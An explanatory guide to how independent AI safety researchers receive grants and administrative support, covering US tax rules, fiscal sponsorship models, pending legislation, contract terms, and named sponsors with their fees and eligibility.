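# Administrative support for independent AI safety researchers

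## What does a researcher without an employer have to arrange?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or goals their developers never intended. Many AI safety researchers work at AI companies, universities, government institutes or nonprofits. Independent researchers have no employer or university post and live on grants or savings while they do their research. An example is a programmer who lives on a one-year grant while she studies the inner workings of language models. Doctoral students on university stipends do not count as independent, nor do salaried employees of small nonprofits, even if the nonprofit itself depends on one grant after another.

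Small grants make independent research possible. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and is housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. Few other funders made grants in AI safety then, as one of the fund's managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and many more do now. But a grant doesn't come with the administrative support that an employer provides. Various nonprofits and companies fill this gap by holding grants, running payroll, arranging visas and insurance, opening computing accounts or lending an institutional name.

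### What an employer would have done

An independent has to do the following alone, pay someone else to do it, or go without.

- Receiving the money. A funder pays into the employer's account, and the employer's legal status settles which funders can pay at all.
- Withholding tax. A US employer deducts income tax from each pay cheque and pays part of the payroll taxes itself. Nobody does either for a person on a direct grant, which is a grant that the funder pays to the researcher personally.
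- Benefits, such as health cover, a retirement plan and disability insurance. US employees generally have unemployment insurance too, and contractors generally do not.
- A visa. Many work visas require an employer to apply on the worker's behalf, so a researcher who wants to move abroad may need an organisation before needing anything else.
- Insurance against legal claims that arise from the work.
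- Compute, the field's word for computing power, much of it rented time on specialised chips. A laboratory has accounts and a purchasing department. An independent has a credit card.
- Signing contracts. Someone has to put a name to the data agreement or the desk rental, and an independent who signs is personally answerable for it.
- An institutional name, to print under the author's own on a paper and to enter on application forms that ask for one.

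Newcomers often know little about these arrangements. When a friend urged Jackson Wagner to try living on research grants, he searched the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, and found few answers about how people managed. In *Grantees*, Wagner (2022) put his questions to people who had done it. He did not know whether a tax office would treat a grant as salary, business income or "something wild like gambling winnings", whether a $50,000 grant was worth more or less than a $50,000 salary, or whether he should set up a company or a foundation to receive it. He also asked how grantees got health cover and saved for retirement, and whether anyone with a family could plan on grants for a whole career. He suspected that he was missing questions, and his list omits visas, compute and contracts.

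The shortest reply was that a grantee is essentially a freelancer and should read what freelancers read. Several American respondents agreed that a dollar of grant money was worth less to them than a dollar of salary. Other answers depended on where people lived. A grantee in Brazil had paid a lawyer, who concluded that the grant was exempt from income tax, while an Australian grantee concluded from his tax office's website that he owed tax on his.

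The respondents disagreed about job security. Steven Byrnes, a grant-funded researcher in the United States, argued that winning a grant one year is strong evidence that a researcher can win one the next, since they now have more experience and better connections. Another respondent, who posts as Linch, thought this overstated for first grants, because funders often pay newcomers to test whether the work suits them, and the test can be worth paying for even at a 20% chance of an outstanding result. At those odds most first grants would not succeed, and Linch advised people on grants of three months or a year not to think of them as secure jobs unless the funder had explicitly said so. The thread is four years old and draws on the experience of a dozen or so people, so its tax advice is not a reliable guide for 2026, but it is better evidence of what an intelligent mid-career person could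 fail to find out.

### From the offer to the first month

*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* put the cost of ten person-years, split between career transitions and independent research, at roughly $1 million, or about $100,000 per person-year. Suppose a software engineer in the United States asks a funder for $100,000 to spend twelve months on a research project, and the funder agrees.

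The researcher first has to settle who will receive the money. If the funder can pay individuals, she gets a grant agreement in her own name. One British respondent in Wagner's thread was listed in his agreements as an independent contractor, meaning a self-employed person who handles their own taxes and benefits. If the funder cannot pay individuals, she needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told independent researchers in its guidance of 4 March 2026 that they must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply.

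She then has to wait for a decision and the money. SFF says its main grant rounds usually take six to eight months from launch to the announcement of results. A charity normally receives its money about 20 business days after approval, though checks on payments from some charitable accounts can add one to three months. In the slowest cases, someone who applies at launch waits about a year. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026, is meant to be quicker. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) promised applicants who met the first deadline of 23 August an answer by about 23 October. Successful applicants would be paid within a month after that, or later if they were outside the United States.

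The money may arrive in one lump, with no tax taken off. Byrnes once received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year, and he says he avoided a ruinous tax bill only because he used accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it. So in her first month the engineer works out how much of the $100,000 she will have left after tax. She buys a health plan, decides whether she can afford disability insurance and retirement contributions (Byrnes paid for all three himself), opens an account with a cloud computing company and considers what affiliation to list on a draft paper. She may regret resigning early. Byrnes kept his old job until his first one-year grant was final.

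### Why the payee matters

A grant involves a funder, a researcher and sometimes an intermediary, which receives the money and either passes it on to the researcher or spends it on their behalf. US tax law prevents many donors from funding a researcher without an intermediary.

The strictest rule applies to the donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity. The donor gives money to that charity and later recommends grants from the account, normally to public charities. A public charity is a US nonprofit, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, that draws support from many sources and that most funders can pay easily. Under section 4966 (United States Code, *Donor Advised Funds*, 2023), the charity that runs the account owes a 20% tax on any payment from it to an individual. A manager who agreed to the payment knowing it was taxable owes another 5%, up to $10,000. On the engineer's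 $100,000, the charity would owe $20,000 and the manager $5,000. A payment to a public charity normally incurs neither tax.

A narrow exception covers accounts that pay individuals for travel, study or similar purposes. Such an account does not count as a donor-advised fund if the charity appoints the whole selection committee, the donors do not control it, and the charity's board has approved an objective procedure in advance. This makes it a scholarship programme, which is of little use to a donor who wants to fund one particular researcher. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* tells grantmakers that they cannot make grants to individuals, even by a cheque made out to the person. The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed regulations in November 2023 to settle what counts as a donor-advised fund and as a taxable payment. The Council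 on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* still listed them as proposed in May 2026.

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, may pay individuals for study or research under certain conditions. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation must choose recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, follow a procedure the IRS has approved in advance, and plan to collect reports on the work. The grant must also have a permitted purpose, such as achieving a specific objective or producing a report, and most research grants do. A foundation that doesn't meet these conditions owes an excise tax on the grant. For a foundation that wants to support a single researcher once, getting approval may well be more trouble than the grant is worth.

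A foundation also can't avoid the rules on grants to individuals simply by routing the money through an intermediary. The IRS treats the grant as made to the intermediary, rather than to the final recipient, if the foundation has not earmarked it for a named individual and the intermediary chooses the recipient completely independently. An intermediary that only forwards the money is unlikely to meet these conditions.

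A public charity that spends its own general funds doesn't face the tax on donor-advised funds or need the advance approval, so some funders can pay individuals routinely, though they still find it troublesome. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists grants to individuals among those that were legally complex for CEA, and says that such unusual grants took a disproportionate share of CEA's time and risk. Over the years, the manager who wrote it had begun to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle.

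Some newer platforms act as the intermediary themselves. Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons without a sponsor, whereas SFF cannot recommend money for an individual without one. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and philanthropist who is SFF's main donor, has offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons' first round if others match it. Habryka explains that individuals can apply directly because the platform has a nonprofit that receives charitable donations and a separate company that signs contracts with recipients who are not charities. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, the platform provides the fiscal sponsorship itself.

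Manifund, a charity whose invited "regrantors" give away budgets on donors' behalf, does something similar. According to its post *Why self fund your regranting*, Manifund handles the sponsorship, gets the agreement signed and makes the bank transfer, whereas a researcher offered money directly from a donor-advised fund would have to find a sponsor alone. The post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying "Sending money is terrible"; he ran his own grant round in 2021 and handed later payouts to Manifund.

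### Who pays individuals in 2026

The LTFF is closing for good, though directories from earlier in 2026 show it as open or in transition. *Funding*, a list of AI safety funders updated on 19 March, has it taking applications on a rolling basis. Its managers have stepped back and are spending the remaining money, about $2.8 million on existing applicants and similar projects and about $0.9 million to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has its own full-time staff and also gives grants to individuals. Its typical grant is $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

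Several other funders accept applications from people without an organisation. BlueDot Impact runs two schemes of very different size, described in its *Career Transition Grants* and *Rapid Grants*, and both also cover biosecurity. The $1 million round in Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* did not require applicants to have a legal entity. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is open to individuals, teams and organisations.

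| Funder | Usual grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Always open; no stated time yet |
| Lightcone Commons | No set range | About two months after the deadline |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About five days |
| Manifund, grantmaking.ai round of July 2026 | $5,000–$50,000 | About two weeks after the priority deadline |
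| Foresight Institute | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Within eight weeks of a quarterly deadline |

Applicants should confirm the BlueDot and Foresight terms especially, since both may have changed. The applicant's country also matters, because BlueDot lists 23 countries and territories to which it cannot send money, including China, India and Russia. Habryka said that in his experience it was "approximately impossible" to send money to India or Russia. An Indian reader replied that India's law on foreign contributions exempts payment for services, so a research contract might get through where a charitable grant would not. Habryka conceded that this might be a lot easier and said he would look into it.

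It is hard to say how many people live on such money, because these funders publish the number of grants they make, not the number of people they support. The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, according to EA Funds, an average of a little over $42,000 each. At $100,000 per person-year, that would fund about 350 person-years, or around forty people full-time throughout. The number of independent researchers must have been lower at that rate, since the LTFF also funded organisations and other causes, though early grants that paid less per person-year would raise the estimate. BlueDot reports 84 career transition grants averaging about $63,000. Its 1,362 rapid grants average roughly $3,200, too little for most people to live on for long. None of these figures include researchers who live on savings.

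### The kinds of provider

Four kinds of organisation take over parts of the employer's work. A fiscal sponsor receives and administers the grant, and usually keeps a share of it as a fee. An operations provider sells or gives administrative help, such as bookkeeping, without holding the project's money or acting as its legal entity. A virtual research institute is a nonprofit whose members work from wherever they live, and it can receive grants for them and give them an affiliation. In Wagner's thread, Byrnes named Theiss, Ronin and IGDORE as examples. He said their advantage is that the funder officially pays a nonprofit, though they take a cut of every grant. He suspected that they could also handle government grants, which involve heavy paperwork. A fellowship programme selects researchers and supports them for a fixed term, often with a stipend and mentors.

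The kinds overlap. The AI Alignment Foundation offers independent researchers both grants and fiscal sponsorship, according to *Funding*. A place in a programme doesn't always come with an employer. Another respondent in Wagner's thread held a fellowship at an organisation that classed them as an independent contractor. They pointed American readers to the public marketplaces where they can buy a private health plan.

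## How does fiscal sponsorship work?

A fiscal sponsor is legally responsible for a project's spending, but the US tax code does not define fiscal sponsorship, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the "Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026"* (2026). Lawyers and sponsors use the terms in a handbook by Gregory Colvin and Stephanie Petit (2019), which labels each type of arrangement with a letter. *The Models*, a summary of the handbook, ranks the arrangements by how much financial independence the project keeps.

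In Model A sponsorship, the project becomes legally part of the sponsor, which usually employs the people who run it. In Model C sponsorship, the project stays legally separate and the sponsor passes money to it as a grant. These are the two most common models, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*.

### Model A, from application to closure

If the software engineer who wants $100,000 for a year of research has a funder that can pay only public charities, she starts by applying to a sponsor. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes the process at Convergence, a US nonprofit that runs its own AI safety programmes and hosts a handful of outside teams. The applicant sends a short description and has a call about the work, its funder and its start date. Convergence then considers whether the work is charitable and fits its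 mission, where the money comes from, and whether it has room for another team. It promises a decision within two weeks of the call. At Raft, another sponsor, the board of directors must also approve the application, according to Raft's *How we work*.

The two sides then sign an agreement covering their responsibilities, the sponsor fee, the financial reports and the terms for leaving. From then on, the engineer's project has no legal existence of its own. Its assets, debts, income, expenses, employees and volunteers are the sponsor's, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*.

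The funder pays the grant to the sponsor. The Bush Foundation, a US grantmaker, treats the sponsor as both applicant and grantee, and typically wants to see the signed sponsorship agreement with the application (*Fiscal sponsorship information*). This requirement, like SFF's, is awkward for the engineer, because the sponsor wants to know who will pay before it agrees to host her. Convergence looks for "strong funding prospects", so serious interest from a funder may be enough to start talks.

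Next the sponsor takes its fee. At 7%, roughly Convergence's rate, the fee on $100,000 would be $7,000. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, charges a percentage of the money each project receives, according to its *FAQs*, whereas Convergence charges a percentage of what the project spends. If the engineer stopped halfway through the year, a fee on spending would take less of the grant.

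The rest goes into a restricted fund, which the sponsor tracks separately and may use only for the purpose the funder gave it for. The fund is normally a line in the sponsor's accounts, not a bank account in the engineer's name. Ashgro's project leads can check their balance on an online portal, and Convergence sends its teams regular reports of cash and spending.

Ashgro hires the project lead as an employee, so the engineer would get a regular pay cheque with tax already taken off. The sponsor also pays the project's other bills directly. It is formally the customer for any cloud computing she uses, because the project is not a legal entity and can't sign the contract itself. The sponsor has the final say on spending, and Northeastern University School of Law warns that waiting for approval can slow a project.

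Most US charities above a certain size report their income, spending and pay to the IRS each year on Form 990. The sponsor files this form and includes a Model A project's finances in its own figures, so outsiders may learn little about the project from it. Even when a charity houses a project in a subsidiary company, it does not have to show separately how the project raised or spent its money, as the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf explained in CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money*.

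The arrangement ends when the money runs out, the work is complete or one side leaves. A project that continues can move to another sponsor or become an independent charity. Northeastern University School of Law advises projects to discuss leaving with the sponsor early, because the process can be complex.

### Model C and how it differs

Under Model C the sponsor is a grantmaker and the engineer is its grantee. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the process begins when a person or organisation applies to the sponsor. The sponsor vets and approves the applicant, and the two sign a grant agreement. Donors and foundations then give money to the sponsor, which grants it to the applicant. The grantee reports back so that the sponsor can check that the money was spent on the agreed charitable purpose. Some arrangements last for years, while others exist only so that a project can receive one particular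 grant. The second kind may suit a researcher with a single offer from a donor-advised fund.

The grantee is often an organisation but can be an individual. *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), a revenue ruling (the IRS's published opinion on how tax law applies to a set of facts), confirmed that charitable foundations may pay individuals "on a true charitable basis". Foundations should record each recipient's name and address, the amount and the purpose. An engineer who received a Model C grant in her own name would be in much the same position as someone on a direct grant.

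Under Model C, if the engineer asked donors to support her personally, the sponsor would only be passing on gifts meant for her, and the donors would lose their tax deductions. Nonprofit Law Blog recommends that individuals raise money as authorised volunteers of the sponsor, for the project's purposes, so that the sponsor can still withhold the grant if the project breaks the agreement. A grantee organisation should typically not do the fundraising itself, because in some states it might have to register as a commercial fundraiser, and both it and the sponsor could face penalties if it failed to register.

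A sponsor's grant can also have tighter terms than a direct grant. Sponsors typically do not make Model C grants for general support, because charity law does not otherwise bind the grantee, so the engineer would have to specify what the money was for. Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance. A researcher who needs the grant to pay her rent would find that hard, so she should ask about it before signing.

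The table compares the two models for a researcher who works alone in the United States.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money? | The sponsor, until it spends it | The sponsor, until it makes the grant; then the researcher or her organisation |
| Who employs the researcher? | Usually the sponsor | Nobody, unless she sets up an organisation that employs her |
| Who bears liability? | The sponsor takes on the project's liabilities | The researcher or her organisation, though the sponsor must ensure that the money serves a charitable purpose |
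| Who pays the bills? | The sponsor | The researcher or her organisation, from the grant |
| Who files? | The sponsor files for the project and its payroll; she files a personal tax return | The sponsor reports the grant; she handles her own taxes and any her organisation owes |

The two models also leave different public records. On Form 990, a charity names each US organisation it granted more than $5,000, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation. It reports grants to US individuals only as totals, with the number of recipients. The list of grants would therefore name the engineer's company if it took a Model C grant, but would not name the engineer if she took the grant personally.

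A researcher who works alone may also come across Model B, in which the project belongs to the sponsor, as in Model A, but an independent contractor carries it out. The sponsor pays the contractor, who accounts for their own income and covers the project's expenses.

Applicants can't always tell from the words "fiscal sponsorship" what a charity is offering, so the engineer should ask every sponsor which model it uses and whether she would be its employee. The lawyer Erin Bradrick wants to reserve the term for Model A. Her partner at Nonprofit Law Blog agrees, partly because people who confuse the models draw up faulty agreements.

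### Why the sponsor has to control the money

In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to a charity but not gifts to a friend. If charities could forward money to anyone a donor named, donors could deduct gifts to friends by sending them through a charity. Tax lawyers call a charity that forwards money in this way a conduit. The IRS developed its position on conduits in a series of revenue rulings in the 1960s, several of them about charities that sent money abroad.

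In *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963), the IRS considered gifts to US charities that passed money to foreign ones. Donors could not deduct gifts they made to a foreign charity directly. The IRS worked through five examples and refused the deduction in three:

- A foreign charity had set up a US charity to raise money and send it the proceeds.
- A US charity's charter committed it to send its donations to a foreign charity.
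- A US charity had agreed to raise money for a foreign one and told donors that the money would go there.

The IRS reasoned that in these cases the US charity received the gift in name only. It allowed the deduction where a US charity made grants from its general funds for purposes it had reviewed and approved. It also allowed the deduction where the foreign organisation was a subsidiary that the US charity completely controlled.

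That left open whether a charity could approve a project first and then raise money for it by name. The IRS accepted this in *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966). The charity in that case wanted to support specific projects, such as scientific research, by a foreign organisation or people connected with it. Its board approved each project before fundraising began and required the grantee to account for the money. The board could withdraw approval at any time and spend the money on other charitable purposes. The charity refused gifts if the donor required it to pass them on to the foreign organisation. Donors could deduct their gifts because the charity had "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use", a test the IRS had set out in 1962. Model C follows the same sequence of approval, fundraising and grant.

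Those two rulings are about the donor's deduction, while *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) is about the charity's own tax exemption. The IRS held that a charity did not endanger its exemption by giving part of its funds to organisations that were not tax-exempt, because it limited the money to specific projects that furthered its own purposes, kept control and discretion over the use of the money, and kept records showing that the money had served charitable purposes. A sponsor relies on this reasoning when it pays a project without charitable status.

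Under the rulings, a funder can give $100,000 with the engineer's project in mind, and the sponsor can raise money for the project by name. But the sponsor must be able to refuse a payment, and to redirect the money if, say, she drops the research to build a commercial product. She can't negotiate this power away, because an agreement that obliged the sponsor to pay her regardless of what she did would make the sponsor a conduit.

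Northeastern University School of Law warns that a sponsor can lose its own tax exemption if it supervises its projects too loosely. The accounting firm EY (2018) described a case in which the IRS decided that a US charity had been a conduit for a foreign organisation. The charity had raised money in the United States and passed it on without controlling its use, and it had no documents showing how the money was spent. According to an IRS training text, a court in 1987 rejected the agency's claim that one charity was a mere conduit, but another court ruled for the agency in 1997 in a dispute about donor control.

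### What Congress may change

Congress is considering specific penalties for conduits. On 22 July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 15 to send H.R. 9721, the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, to the full House, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). It was still a bill on 20 August, when Adler & Colvin, a law firm that specialises in nonprofits, summarised it in *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026).

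The House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9721* (2026) sets out the penalties for an "improper conduit arrangement", in which a charity collects contributions for a specific person or organisation without tax-exempt status and fails to exercise discretion and control over the money. A charity that knowingly transferred money under such an arrangement would owe 20% of it, and a manager who knowingly agreed would owe 5%, the same rates as for payments from donor-advised funds to individuals. If the charity did not then recover the money or otherwise correct the transfer, it would owe a further 100%, or $100,000 in the engineer's case. Donors would also lose their deductions.

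A sponsor that already follows the rulings from the 1960s should not owe any of this. But the bill would leave the Treasury to clarify what counts as "discretion and control", and sponsors might respond by asking for more receipts and approving expenses more slowly. Model C sponsors have more reason to worry, since they hand the money to someone else.

Sponsors would also have to report each arrangement on Form 990, with its activities, amounts and dates. They would not have to list individuals as parties but would have to name one person in charge. Adler & Colvin take this to be the project's leader, who in the engineer's case would be the engineer. But the committee's text refers to the principal officer who manages the arrangement on the charity's behalf, and this person could equally be a member of the sponsor's staff. The changes would apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2027.

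In April 2026, the Treasury announced a plan to revise Form 990 that covers fiscal sponsorship. Nothing changes immediately, because the Treasury must first publish proposed regulations and take public comments, as National Law Review's *IRS Form 990 Is Changing; Here's Why Your Nonprofit Should Pay Attention* points out.

### Contract terms that matter to one researcher

Much of what sponsors write about their agreements is for small organisations with a budget and several staff. A researcher working alone should focus on the clauses that affect her daily work and her ability to leave.

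**Intellectual property and publication.** In Model A, the project's assets belong to the sponsor. Under US copyright law, an employer also owns what an employee writes as part of the job, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing. Without such an agreement, the sponsor could own the engineer's code, datasets and draft papers. She can ask for a clause that gives her the rights or commits the sponsor to release the work under an open licence. She should also ask whether anyone at the sponsor has to approve a paper before she publishes it, because she might need approval even if she owns the copyright. The default in Model C is better for the researcher because she is not the sponsor's employee. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran a Model C programme as of April 2026 and told applicants that when a sponsorship ends, "the work of the project remains the work of the project".

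The agreement or the sponsor's policies should state which purchases need approval, who gives it and how long it takes. The engineer's most likely problem is a large, urgent computing bill. She could ask the sponsor to approve a yearly budget in advance, so that she needs permission only for costs outside it.

**Hiring.** If the engineer wants a research assistant under Model A, the sponsor must employ the assistant. At Convergence Analysis, the project recruits and manages its own team, while Convergence hires the team members as employees or contractors and pays them. Under Model C, the engineer could hire anyone she liked within the terms of the grant, but she would have to run the payroll herself.

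**Lobbying and campaigning.** A US charity may not do substantial lobbying on legislation or take part in any political campaign. A Model A project is part of the charity that sponsors it, so its lobbying counts toward a limit shared by all the sponsor's projects. Ashgro says it can give only limited support to work such as a paper in favor of proposed AI safety legislation. It can support non-partisan research and policy analysis, but not a candidate's campaign, even if the candidate intends to push for AI safety measures. These limits will rarely affect someone who studies the inner workings of language models, but a policy researcher who expects to endorse bills should ask how much lobbying the sponsor will allow and whether it wants to see drafts first.

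**Unspent money.** Suppose the engineer takes a job after eight months, with $31,000 left in her fund. Under Model A the money belongs to the sponsor, so she can't keep it. The sponsor might return it to the funder, give it to another charity that will continue the work, or spend it on a similar project of its own. The funder's grant agreement may specify which. If it doesn't, the sponsorship agreement should, and it should also cover whether the sponsor refunds any of its fee.

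**The right to leave.** A researcher who falls out with her sponsor will want to move the remaining money elsewhere. Charitable money normally has to go to another charity that will accept the project, so she needs to find a new sponsor before she leaves. The agreement should state how much notice each side must give, which organisations can take over, how long the transfer may take and whether the sponsor charges for it. It should cover equipment, code and online accounts as well as cash. Some agreements set a date for both sides to review the arrangement and either renew or end it, according to a guide from UMass Law. A review date would suit a one-year grant well. These terms matter even if relations stay good, because a sponsor's financial trouble can put its projects' money at risk.

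### What the researcher does not get

Because the sponsor is tax-exempt, it pays no income tax on the $100,000, and the donor may be able to deduct the gift. The engineer still owes normal income tax on any of the money she receives as salary. Ashgro tells applicants that this applies to both project leads and employees.

The sponsor doesn't normally supply the money either. Convergence Analysis leaves both the fundraising and the research to the people it hosts. If one organisation offers both sponsorship and funding, a researcher should still check whether the grant needs a separate application. With a sponsor but no funder, the engineer could receive a grant but would have no money to live on.

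## Who offers these services, whom do they accept and what do they charge?

At least eight charities offer fiscal sponsorship to AI safety projects in 2026, but only two, Ashgro and the AI Alignment Foundation, specifically say they support independent researchers. Most of the others work mainly with teams.

AISafety.com, a website that catalogues AI safety courses, funders and jobs, lists seven sponsors in its *Founder Toolkit* (2026, updated 24 March), alongside incubators and venture capital firms. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues built the page because a shortage of organisations seemed to be holding the field back (*Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, 2026). Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, had suggested it after repeatedly sending founders the same links.

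An independent researcher who doesn't want to start an organization might never look at the list. Its entries are only a sentence or two long and don't give fees or eligibility rules. It also omits Convergence Analysis, which hosts outside teams. The list is a good source of names, but researchers have to write to the sponsors to learn their terms.

### How the supply grew

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is the oldest of the specialists. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It supports work on existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. BERI began with a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a volunteer director who was also a full-time AI safety researcher.

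BERI's first clients were at universities, which find it hard to hire someone quickly for a small job. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, held its first conference outside working hours, university staff couldn't help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the centre a web developer, which freed a student from looking after the website. In its 2017 funding proposal, BERI expected to help some individual researchers too, but it planned to work mostly with universities because many researchers were there.

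University groups got this help free because donors paid for it. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Some of that money was for particular collaborations and some for BERI itself.

Two more sponsors started in 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, set up a programme to launch or speed up outside projects, mainly on global catastrophic risks, according to the nonprofit's *Special Projects*. The other, Ashgro, may have grown out of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers enter the field. In an older mission statement from its tax filings, Ashgro promised help for "new and aspiring AI Safety researchers", which sounds more like AI Safety Support's work than fiscal sponsorship, though this doesn't prove a link.

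Ashgro took in about $80,000 in 2022. Its income doubled from $2.1 million in 2023 to $4.2 million in 2024, according to its 2024 Form 990, which Siviq reproduces. Spending rose even faster over the same period, from about $0.5 million to $2.7 million. At the end of 2024, Ashgro held $2.9 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes.

SparkWell, a programme of the nonprofit Anti Entropy, came later. So did Beacon, which *Founder Toolkit* still described as new in March 2026.

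BERI has meanwhile become much larger. In an April 2026 post, it reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and more than $8.26 million in grants in 2025. It is unclear whether all 115 collaborations are active, because BERI's home page uses "over 115" for all the groups it has ever supported, while a counter on the same page puts that total above 150. It is also unclear from the post whether BERI received the $8.26 million or paid it out. On its home page, BERI reports $33 million in programme spending since 2017, so it has handled far more money than Ashgro had by the end of 2024.

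### Sponsors that suit an individual

The software engineer with $100,000 for a year of research should probably try Ashgro first. Its examples of strong candidates include an independent technical AI safety researcher who has received a grant, which is almost exactly her situation. Ashgro looks for AI safety projects that depend mainly on grants or donations and are too small, or may be too short-lived, to justify their own charity. It typically charges 5–10% of a project's income, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees.

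Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, and its 2024 Form 990 supports this. The form lists 61 people outside the United States, with 34 in Europe, 17 in East Asia and the Pacific, two in South Asia, and the rest in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. About $1.2 million, more than 40% of Ashgro's spending, went to these regions. Filers report regions rather than countries, so the form doesn't show whether the two people in South Asia were in India, where Habryka had found it so hard to send money.

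The filing also shows that Ashgro spent about $921,000 on contract services and $835,000 on ordinary wages in 2024. Many of the people it pays may therefore be contractors, although Ashgro says it hires project leads as employees. An applicant outside the United States may want to ask whether she would be an employee or a contractor.

It is less clear how many lone researchers Ashgro hosts. The clients who praise Ashgro on its home page lead group projects: AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, and Timaeus, a research organisation. The first project listed in the 2024 filing is Apart Research, which runs hackathons and fellowships and spent about $521,000 that year, a fifth of Ashgro's total. But charities have to describe only their largest programmes on Form 990, so the filing would not show individual researchers living on $100,000 each, even if Ashgro hosted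 a dozen of them.

The AI Alignment Foundation also looks promising for the engineer. According to *Founder Toolkit*, it supports independent researchers, educational programmes and engineers who build tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, so she could qualify as a researcher or as a toolmaker. An undated copy of *Founder Toolkit* instead lists an "Alignment Foundation", which is probably the same sponsor.

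Beacon offers sponsorship, administrative support and "bureaucracy shielding" to researchers who work on catastrophic risks. Its emphasis on researchers is encouraging for someone who works alone. Because Beacon is so new, an applicant should ask how many projects it hosts, how much money it holds for them and who would take over if a key member of staff left.

Convergence Analysis wants programmes that will start within six months and spend at least $100,000 a year, which makes the engineer a borderline case. Its fee of 7% of spending would take about $6,500 of her $100,000, leaving about $93,500 for the research, so she would meet the minimum only if Convergence counted its own fee. She should ask about this on the introductory call. Its past and present sponsees are Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense and a research partnership with a team in Oxford, all of which sound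 bigger than a one-person project.

### Sponsors that mainly host teams

Rethink Priorities offers many other services alongside sponsorship. It will run a project's hiring rounds, train its managers, organise its events and review its grant applications, but it won't write the applications or speak to funders. It can hire staff through its own US and UK entities. In other countries it uses an employer of record, a company that legally employs a worker where the organisation directing the work has no entity.

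Independent researchers have little use for hiring rounds or management training, and Rethink Priorities takes on projects much larger than theirs. According to its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, it supported seven projects in 2024 with a combined forecast spend of $6.45 million, an average of more than $900,000 each. They included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI development. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had brought in 114 staff for 15 projects, an average of between seven and eight people each.

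SparkWell takes projects for 6, 12 or 24 months and expects them to leave afterwards. During that time, they test their idea, meet a mentor and work through the steps of becoming a separate organisation. SparkWell provides a company card, a bank account and bookkeeping for 7% of the money the project raises or receives in that time. AI Safety Brazil, which works with government and civil society, was among its early members and joined the 24-month track. SparkWell would suit the engineer if she planned to turn her research into a nonprofit, but if she only wanted a year of pay cheques, she would spend time preparing for an organisation she didn't intend to start.

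BERI still works mainly with university groups, but an advertisement for a deputy director shows that it also offers operational support and sponsorship to "other projects", so a researcher without a university post could ask for help. BERI also hires people on behalf of the groups it supports, and a university group could use this arrangement to pay an independent researcher. In April 2026, for example, BERI was looking to employ a part-time assistant for a robotics safety laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week at $35–50 an hour.

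Some sponsors serve a single place, such as the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which offers Model A sponsorship to student-led AI safety teams at Harvard and MIT, according to Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*. Others accept almost any charitable work. Players Philanthropy Fund, for example, hosts more than 600 projects worldwide and has a streamlined process for new ones. With that many projects, it may well be used to small budgets, but its staff may need an explanation of why a language model researcher has to spend $20,000 on renting chips.

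### Operations providers

An operations provider can do an independent researcher's bookkeeping but can't receive a grant on the researcher's behalf. Impact Ops offers organisations "consultancy and hands-on support", as quoted in *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*. It helps with finance, recruitment and setting up new legal entities. It best suits people who already have an organisation or have decided to start one.

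Sponsors also use operations providers. SparkWell has outsourced its accounting and bookkeeping to Impact Ops, whose co-founder Andrew Leeke left to run SparkWell day to day. One reader of SparkWell's launch announcement was confused by the overlap in staff and asked why anyone would choose one over the other. The reply was that SparkWell takes in projects that are still testing an idea, while Impact Ops works for people who have their own entity or want help creating one.

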